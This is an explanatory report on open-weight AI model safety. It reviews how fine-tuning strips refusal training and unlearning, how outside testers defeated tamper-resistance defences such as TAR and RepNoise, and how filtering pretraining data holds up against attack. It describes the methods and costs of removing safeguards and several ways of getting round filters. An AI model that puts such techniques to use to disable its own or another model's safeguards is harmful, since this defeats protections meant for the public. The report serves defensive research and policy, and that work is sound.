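# Should rules for open-weight AI models require safety measures during pretraining?

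## Open weights and the stages at which safety measures are added

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI and OpenAI have all released open-weight models. Developers add many of their safety measures late in a model's development, after it has gained its abilities, and people who have the parameters can remove these measures. Some researchers and policy writers therefore want the law to require safety measures during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The measure they mention most often is removing dangerous material from the pretraining data.

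### What the weights are

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result into a prediction of the next word or fragment of a word. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that the model multiplies by. Training sets their values, and whatever the model has learned is in them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechInformed.

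A developer can keep a model's weights on its own machines and let customers send requests over the internet, either in an app or through an API, an interface that other programs can use. Models offered this way, such as Anthropic's Claude, are usually called closed models. A developer can also put the weights online for download. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with their weights, training data and code. Most of what people loosely call open-source AI is less open than that last level, because the developer keeps the training data and code private. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This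 matters for any rule about pretraining, because someone who downloads a typical open-weight model cannot directly see what its developer put into the training data or left out.

Anyone with suitable computers and software can run the model once they have downloaded the weights. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, but requires certain businesses to sign a separate agreement if they sell access to it. These conditions are legal, and nothing in the downloaded file enforces them.

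### Why a release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released with open weights the same year and that users were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have stopped offering the file, but it could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

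Repairs face the same difficulty. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the correction takes effect only where users choose to install it. (Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, wrote the framework jointly.) A user with bad intentions will keep the faulty copy. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision.

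The developer of an open-weight model also can't monitor how it is used on private computers. The provider of a closed model sees the requests that come in, so it can look for signs of misuse, check who its customers are and ban some of them. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues judge a significant barrier for casual misusers. Removal does little to stop a determined person who can find a copy elsewhere.

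### From raw data to other people's changes

To make a model, a developer first gathers an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and removes duplicates and junk. In pretraining, the model goes through trillions of words and word fragments, predicting each one from those before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more likely. Casper and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

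A model that has only been pretrained can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then shape how it behaves through post-training, a series of smaller stages in which they train it on examples of good answers, reward it for better ones and teach it to refuse harmful requests. Post-training also makes models more capable, and Bengio and colleagues report that it accounts for a growing share of recent improvement.

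After a model's weights are released, other people can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small dataset, for instance to make it better at drafting legal documents or at a language with few speakers. Fine-tuning can also be used for tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal states in a way that removes safeguards or adds harmful abilities. Tampering can happen by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets eroded a model's safety training.

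Developers can add safety measures at each of these points. The table follows the classifications in Casper and colleagues and in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

| Stage | Safety measures that can sit there | What a person who holds the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Filtering out documents on chosen dangerous subjects | Has nothing to switch off; must teach the model the missing material |
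| Pretraining | Adding or altering training text, or changing the training method, to shape what the model learns | Can train against the result; habits of behaviour seem to give way sooner than gaps in technical knowledge |
| Post-training | Training the model to refuse; unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge already acquired; training meant to resist tampering | Can undo most of it with a short fine-tuning run |
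| Testing before release | Audits with full access, including tests of what the model can do after deliberate tampering | Has nothing to switch off; the tests inform the decision to release |
| Release | Filters on requests and answers, monitoring, identity checks, bans, release in steps | Can delete the filters; the other controls do not reach a private copy |
| After release | Corrected versions, withdrawal of downloads, hidden marks for tracing copies | Can keep the old version, and can remove the marks with some effort |

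The first and third rows differ in what the model's weights contain. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights and trains the model not to reveal it, so an attacker only has to undo that training. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself, but Casper and colleagues note that this is hard once a model has learned it. If the material was never in the training data, the attacker has to find it and train the model on it. In one experiment by AISI and two partners, models trained on filtered data withstood hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training.

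That is a difference of degree. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, and that the realistic aim is to make this laborious. The useful measure is therefore tamper resistance, meaning how much data, computation or skill an attacker needs to restore an unwanted ability. For the largest models, the computers required are an obstacle in themselves, and Tse and colleagues think the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But a model's safeguards need to be removed only once, because whoever removes them can post the result. Thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards are already in circulation.

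### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

The most capable open-weight models come from China. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the leader on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka takes a model's score on an index built for comparing models over time and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 177 days behind. The lead changes quickly, and in September it belonged to Xiaomi, a maker of consumer electronics and electric cars, according to *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026).

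Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Hugging Face's autumn report gives two to five months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). All these figures compare only public models, and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. It is also not obvious that the general gap is closing. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 trailed by 71 days at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days in early 2025 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64 days in November 2026, which looks more like fluctuation than a trend.

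Dangerous skills matter more here than general scores, and the best public measurements are of hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, on which Z.AI's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a 32-step intrusion that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. A full-length attempt at a network attack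 cost about $85 with the closed models, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model.

AISI cautioned that the closed models GLM-5.2 had caught up with dated from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models. Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, as The Decoder reported. A lag measured in months can therefore hide a wide difference in ability just after the leading models have improved sharply. The lag is still short, and AISI describes it as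 a period in which defenders can prepare before the same abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

Developers also build new open models by adapting existing ones. Hugging Face counts more than 170,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Most of the very large open models that American organisations published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of an earlier Hugging Face report. The main exceptions were models from Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI. Because adapters start from pretrained weights, they inherit the original developer's choices about data. A safety measure applied during pretraining therefore has wide reach, but foreign models are a problem for any national rule. A rule confined to the most capable models would also miss most downloads. The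 same account reports that, among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters make up 83 percent of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion make up 1 percent.

### What openness is good for

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and publishing its weights lets others use it without that expense. Mozilla's examples are a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Hospitals or law firms can run a model on their own machines, which keeps confidential records in-house. Users also don't have to depend on a supplier who might alter or retire the model they have built on.

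Researchers also benefit, because some work on how models function inside, including some of AISI's own safety research, requires the weights. Outsiders can test a developer's claims and attack the model with the tools a real adversary would use. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread influence over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that an American ban would give the worldwide market to Chinese developers and make the safety problem worse.

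Several of these advocates have a stake in open weights. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and Z.AI publishes open-weight models. But AISI, which focuses on security, lists many of the same advantages, and few people in the debate deny them. The disagreement is about models that could do serious harm. Bengio and colleagues say only that the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous.

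Most of the uses above would still be possible if some dangerous knowledge were removed from the model. A speech model for te reo Māori, for example, does not need knowledge of virology. Computer security is more difficult, because defenders and attackers use much the same knowledge. Pretraining measures are appealing in large part because, if they work, a developer can publish the weights and withhold only a narrow range of abilities.

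### The question for the law

If safeguards added after pretraining can be removed and those added during pretraining last longer, should the law require safeguards during pretraining? If so, for which models, and in what form?

A developer can add a content filter to a finished model in an afternoon, but cannot remove a document from the data the model has already been trained on. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover that its data filtering failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again from scratch. A rule about pretraining therefore has to apply before training starts, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do. A regulator who first sees the model just before release can delay or forbid publication, but requiring the developer to filter the data at that point would mean requiring it to train a new model.

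## How well safeguards added after pretraining survive modification

A rule that applies before training begins is worth imposing only if later safeguards fail once people can change the weights. There is strong evidence that the safeguards in common use do fail. The evidence is nearly as strong that defences designed to resist tampering also fail, though most tests of these defences used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading models.

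### Refusal training and the knowledge underneath

Refusal training makes a refusal the model's most likely reply to a harmful request. The model mostly keeps what it learned about pathogens during pretraining, since refusal training doesn't require removing it.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured willingness and knowledge separately. They measured knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves, but answering them takes expertise closely related to dangerous knowledge. They measured willingness by counting how often a model answered 283 openly dangerous questions about biological weapons. They tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing the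 safeguards.

Models with their safeguards intact were typically willing to answer fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous questions, while those with their safeguards removed answered up to 95 percent. Fine-tuning on 51 examples was enough to produce this change. Scores on the biology part of the WMDP benchmark hardly changed. They depended on model size, ranging from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest, with or without safeguards.

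Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how much a model can help someone with bad intentions by multiplying the share of questions it answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. They call the difference between a model's score with its safeguards removed and its score with them intact the safety gap. For example, a model that answers 85 percent of the questions correctly would score 0.04 if it complied with 5 percent of dangerous requests and 0.81 if it complied with 95 percent. A smaller model that answers 55 percent correctly would score only 0.52 at 95 percent compliance. The gap therefore widens as models get larger and know more, and it did so in both families tested, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The intact models scored about the same regardless of size, so a developer who tests only the intact model will not see the danger growing.

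The measure is rough. A model that guessed on every multiple-choice question would score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may be worse at real dangerous tasks than at the harmless stand-ins, in which case the score overstates the risk. Fine-tuning made answers to ordinary trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. A second removal technique, which involves no training, left answer quality about the same.

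*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that harmless fine-tuning also makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests, though the effect is milder than that of hostile fine-tuning. The probable cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training tends to overwrite the effects of old training. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce refusals, and training on legal drafts, for example, does nothing to preserve the refusals.

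Newer measurements show the same pattern. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering.

### Unlearning and TAR

Unlearning aims to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. A developer trains the model to do badly on a "forget set" of text about the dangerous subject and well on a "retain set" of text about everything the model should still know. One method, LLMU, increases the model's prediction errors on the forget set. Another, RMU, scrambles the model's internal response to dangerous text until it resembles random noise.

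The first serious attempt to make unlearning permanent was TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method starts with ordinary unlearning and then rehearses the attack. In each of 750 rounds, the developer simulates a short hostile fine-tuning run, checks how much the attacker would gain, and adjusts the original weights so that the next such run gains less. Written out, the training looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

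λ₁ · E[ L_attack( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over several kinds of attack. L_attack is low when the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text are still uncertain. L_keep is low when the model still handles ordinary text well. The two λs weight these two aims. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues weighted resistance four times as heavily as ordinary ability.

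Researchers usually state the strength of such a defence as the number of training steps it withstands. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples, and the training program measures the error in its predictions and slightly adjusts the weights being trained to reduce it. Batch sizes vary, so step counts from different papers are only loosely comparable. A thousand steps might cover 8,000 examples in one experiment and 64,000 in another.

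Tamirisa and colleagues tried 26 hostile fine-tuning runs, most of them 500 steps long, on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives their results for biology as percentages of correct answers, where guessing would score 25%.

| Safeguard | Dangerous-subject proxy, before attack | Same test, average after attack | Other subjects, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
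| LLMU | 29.9 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| TAR | 28.1 | 35.2 | 54.7 |

All three methods appear to have worked before the attack. Afterwards, the two ordinary unlearning methods had lost most of their effect, while TAR had kept most of its effect. TAR did as well in chemistry and computer security, where its scores after attack were 27.1 and 28.6. Across the three fields, it lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that were not included in its training. When they used it to protect refusals instead of removing knowledge, it was much less effective, lowering the success rate of attacks from about 73 percent to the low sixties.

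### What outside testers found

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton University and Google (2024) tested the model that TAR's developers had released by repeating three of the developers' own attacks. The developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third brought the biology score back to about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random element in the training. The original figures fell within the range they obtained, so the developers had not misreported anything. But the best run of each attack raised the score above 60 percent, close to its level before unlearning, and a real attacker would keep only the best run.

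Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, another defence from 2024. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The developers' code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, at two of the training settings the worst of five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

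There were also signs that TAR had hidden knowledge without removing it. When Qi and colleagues reformatted the same multiple-choice questions and let an early release answer in its own words, its score rose from the level of guessing to more than 45 percent, without any change to the weights. The developers traced a fault to biology text accidentally included in the retain set, and issued a corrected version that passed this check. But the corrected model was badly damaged in other ways. It often answered questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish, and it scored 5 percent on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 74 percent for the original model. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, 19 percent on one test compared with 4 percent for the original. Qi and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting here too, which would mean that adding one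 safeguard had weakened another.

According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers first claimed that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but have since lowered this to "hundreds of steps" in the current version of their paper. The lower figure is consistent with estimates by Casper and colleagues, who reviewed the published attacks on such defences. They find that ordinary safety training and unlearning fail within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, and that the best methods last several hundred steps in independent tests. The methods' inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Part of this gap may come from counting examples instead of steps, since 300 steps with 32 examples each use nearly 10,000 examples. Judging by TAR and RepNoise, most of it comes from inventors testing against too few attacks.

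Qi and colleagues accept that some of these methods may make attacks harder or protect against accidental damage. They mainly ask developers to state exactly what a safeguard withstands. They compare this with the ratings for safes, one of which certifies only that a safe can resist an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

### Results from 2026

Developers have proposed many more defences since TAR. Two large comparisons published in 2026 tested a good number of them, and neither produced very reassuring results.

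Hossain and colleagues used nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a test of general ability, because an attacker gains little from a model that can no longer reason. All 21 models could be pushed above 0.74 on the harmfulness scale. The TAR defence lowered the worst result by 0.12, but the protected model scored only 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the unprotected one. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026), a much smaller study, follows models throughout an attack and gives credit only for safety and ability together. It ranked TAR last of eleven models, also because of its low general ability.

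The defences did better against a weaker attack. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps and made only 2 percent of the training data harmful, a carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no setting of Booster or TAR that they tried brought the score below 0.82. Such a defence would not stop someone trying to break it, but it might well help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer records containing a few harmful messages.

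Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens when an attacker keeps training the model for longer. They applied six defences to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran the same attack on each at three training speeds, for 3,375 steps. The model became more harmful in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.372 on a similar scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest speed, the six protected models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the unprotected model.

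One defence, VAA, did hold on one model. It kept the harmfulness score of Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, below 0.07 throughout. However, the protected Zephyr was less capable from the outset, scoring 0.425 on a test of general ability where the original scored 0.664. In some other runs, harmfulness rose while ability fell, so the attacker was left with a less capable model. These are real obstacles for an attacker, but Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once per setting and cannot say whether VAA would have survived a longer one.

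They attribute the general failure to each defence anticipating only some kinds of attack. Some defences protect the model against small changes to its weights, and others, like TAR, against a short simulated attack. Still others cause harmful training to damage the model's other abilities. But the developer has to settle on a defence before release, and the attacker can then examine the released model and decide how long to train. Extra effort by the developer does not remove this disadvantage.

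The argument is a persuasive account of the fifteen defences that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed, but it does not prove that a useful defence is impossible. A safeguard need not last forever if breaking it takes more resources than the attacker has. Research in this direction continues, for example in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which scales up the attacks used in training. Longer simulated attacks would still be finite, so any such method should be judged by how much it increases the resources an attacker needs, as measured by people who did not invent it.

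### What tampering costs

Fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards currently costs little. Casper and colleagues say that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, gives a higher figure of about $200 for 10,000 steps on a fairly small model. At that rate, 500 steps would cost about $10. Finding suitable training data may be a greater obstacle than paying for computing, but Casper and colleagues say that nobody knows how large an obstacle it is.

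Each training step costs more on a bigger model. Whether bigger models also need more steps is an open question, and the forum poster knew of no rigorous study of it. The limited evidence suggests that size gives little protection. In a few attacks on larger models, Hossain and colleagues got a harmfulness score of 0.93 from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compared with 0.83 from the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack. This result is preliminary and covers only ordinary refusal training, and 70 billion parameters is a small fraction of the 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3.

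Many people don't need to remove safeguards themselves, because they can download one of the thousands of text models already stripped of them. Casper and colleagues give no exact count, and say that hosting sites struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. The harm is clearest in image generation, where modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children.

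Hossain et al. and Zloczower et al. mostly tested defences meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests. They did not test models that had never learned the dangerous material. Casper et al. think there may be a fundamental limit to how deeply any method can remove knowledge after pretraining. They suggest trying tamper-resistance training during pretraining, and studying models that never learned a subject to find out what real ignorance looks like inside a network.

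## Filtering the pretraining data

To keep a model from learning a dangerous subject, a developer has to find the relevant documents among hundreds of millions and remove them before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of this approach. Researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They trained several versions of the same model from scratch and changed only the data, so they could compare a model trained on the risky material with models that were not.

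### How the filter works

The team started with about 410 million English web documents containing 500 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. They used a smaller collection of 50 billion tokens for annealing, the last part of pretraining, when developers often switch to better or more specialised text. Half of that collection came from the web, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and questions with answers.

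Checking every document with a language model would take a lot of computing, so the filter begins with a word search. To build the word list, O'Brien and colleagues took 15,231 papers that the makers of the WMDP test had collected as examples of risky biology. They had a language model pick out the technical terms in each paper and judge whether each term, on its own, suggested biological risk. They dropped terms that appeared mostly in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. The list includes "filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, but also "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

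Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. About 92 percent of web documents and 91 percent of annealing documents passed this way.

A classifier, which is a small language model trained to sort documents, then scores each remaining document from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be risky. The team trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were journal papers, so the team had a language model rewrite the risky ones as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same facts outside a journal. The classifier scores long documents in pieces, and the whole document is removed if any piece scores above 0.0105, so only documents rated almost certainly harmless are kept.

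Removing so much biology could leave a model with too little general scientific knowledge. The team therefore replaced the documents that the classifier rejected with others that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier. They also repeated a little of the data so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly studied two versions of the filter. The strong filter discards everything the word search flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 percent of the web documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. The weak filter treats the web documents the same way but uses the classifier on the annealing documents, and it removed 4.96 percent of those.

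### Precision, recall and the harmless documents lost

A filter's recall is the share of risky documents that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged documents that are risky. Suppose that 100 documents in a collection of 10,000 are risky, and a filter flags 223 documents, including 98 of the risky ones. Its recall is 98 percent, and its precision is 98 out of 223, or 44 percent. The filter has missed two risky documents and removed 125 harmless ones. Raising the threshold for flagging would keep some of those harmless documents, but would probably let more risky ones through.

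O'Brien and colleagues measured the percentages in this example by running their word search on a test set that included web pages. On a test set without those pages, recall was again 98 percent and precision was 58 percent. They accepted low precision so that the search would miss as little as possible.

Neither test set was a fair sample of the web, and the real loss of harmless documents was probably greater. The team also trained a model with a more lenient filter, which removed a document flagged by the word search only if the classifier scored it above 0.5. That filter removed 0.94 percent of the web documents, compared with 8.42 percent for the strong filter, which used the word search alone. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight out of nine documents that the strong filter removed were harmless, or some 30 million in a collection of 410 million.

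### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues measured risky knowledge with the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, but found that a model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a second version of the test without showing the four options together. In this version, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer and counted the most probable one as its choice.

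The table gives the results as percentages. The general score is the average of four standard tests of academic knowledge, physical common sense, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning.

| Filter | Risky biology, options shown | Risky biology, options hidden | Academic knowledge | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
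| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier used throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. With the options shown, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. That remaining lead may come partly from skill at eliminating wrong answers and partly from real knowledge from neighbouring subjects. Extra practice on multiple-choice questions improved the unfiltered model and a filtered one by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' lower scores.

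Filtering did little harm to general ability. The strong filter lowered the general score by half a point, and the weak filter raised it, mainly by improving reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text might still affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. About half of that went to generating training examples for the classifier.

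These models were weak even for their size. The unfiltered one scored 53 percent on the full WMDP biology test, while Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 72 percent, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a competitive model.

### Attacks on the filtered models

To test how long the effect lasted, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the WMDP collection of risky papers, which they had also used to build the filter. This data was close to ideal for an attacker. The runs lasted up to 10,000 steps and covered about 300 million tokens. For comparison, the team attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training defence that disrupts a model's internal response to dangerous text.

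The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than models protected by existing post-training defences, by more than a factor of ten according to O'Brien and colleagues. Their attack also ran for more steps than those in the ten earlier studies they compared it with, the longest of which stopped at 3,000. The difference is smaller when measured in examples processed. Their attack used 160,000, while the two largest earlier ones, by Tamirisa and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, used at most 64,000.

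The difference was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles instead of the risky papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on risky biology did not change.

Some other attacks did better against the filtered models. In one, the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and adds a calculated disturbance to the model's internal states as it processes a question. This was surprisingly effective when the prompt included the answer options, but not when it left them out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the disturbance made the model better at multiple-choice tests in general. In another attack, they put 16 sample questions with answers into the prompt. The filtered models revealed less than the unfiltered one, but more than the models with circuit breaking. Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt also got round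 the filter.

Adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them more resistant to both sample questions and disturbances of their internal states, and they did about as well as before on the other tests. Their resistance to fine-tuning improved slightly at best.

The attack that the filtered models withstood was inexpensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) interprets the *Deep Ignorance* results to mean that up to 10,000 training steps will restore what the filter kept out. It estimates that one such run would cost an attacker who already has suitable data about $50 in computing.

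Getting the data could cost far more. WMDP's document collections and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce, and that material is fairly harmless. O'Brien and colleagues think a dangerous collection could be much harder to assemble because it would take rarer expertise. This is plausible for biological weapons, but filtering offers less protection where the removed material is easy to find in public.

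### Why missing knowledge takes longer to restore

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post accompanying the paper, describes refusal training and input filters as suppressing knowledge that the model still has. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that similarly found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around an ability and leaves the ability itself in place.

The experiment with Wikipedia articles is good evidence for this account. The articles were not about biological risk, so they could hardly have taught the models the answers to the test. If a protected model answers better after training on them, it must already have had most of the knowledge, and the training must have damaged whatever was suppressing it. The same training made no difference to the filtered models because they had little such knowledge to uncover.

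The speed of recovery is also consistent with this explanation. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared filtered models with models unlearned using the RMU method. Before the fine-tuning attack, the unlearned models were much worse than the filtered ones at predicting text on the unwanted subject. Once it began, the unlearned models regained most of their lost ability almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually. An attacker can undo suppression with one broad change to the weights, but has to teach missing facts more or less one by one.

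O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. This explanation applies less to habits such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere in the data.

A filtered model can still learn the removed material much more easily than an untrained one, since it has already learned scientific English and ordinary biology. The longest attack used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used to train the model.

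### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They spent most of their effort finding a good classifier and tried six methods, from simple lists of dangerous names to detailed instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model.

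They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude write harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions and harmful ones by answering WMDP questions. They ranked the classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. (The filter in the example above, with 44 percent precision and 98 percent recall, would score 0.61.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, but was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data. A much smaller model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94.

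Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered documents and one on the same number of unfiltered documents. The small classifier worked best on its own. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step, the filtered model did slightly better on harmful questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude had written for the test. A developer who had chosen a filter by its F1 score alone would have picked a worse one, which is a reason to judge filters by the models they produce.

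With the best filter, accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 percent reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose, though the mathematics results were noisier.

Filtering had a real but modest effect. The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, and the filtered model still scored two thirds as far above chance as the unfiltered one did. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning the models on harmful data to future work, so their study supports the claim that filtering is selective but provides no evidence on whether its effect lasts.

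### Whether filtering works in larger models

Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Nobody has published a comparable experiment near that size, so the best available evidence comes from training smaller models of several sizes and checking for a trend.

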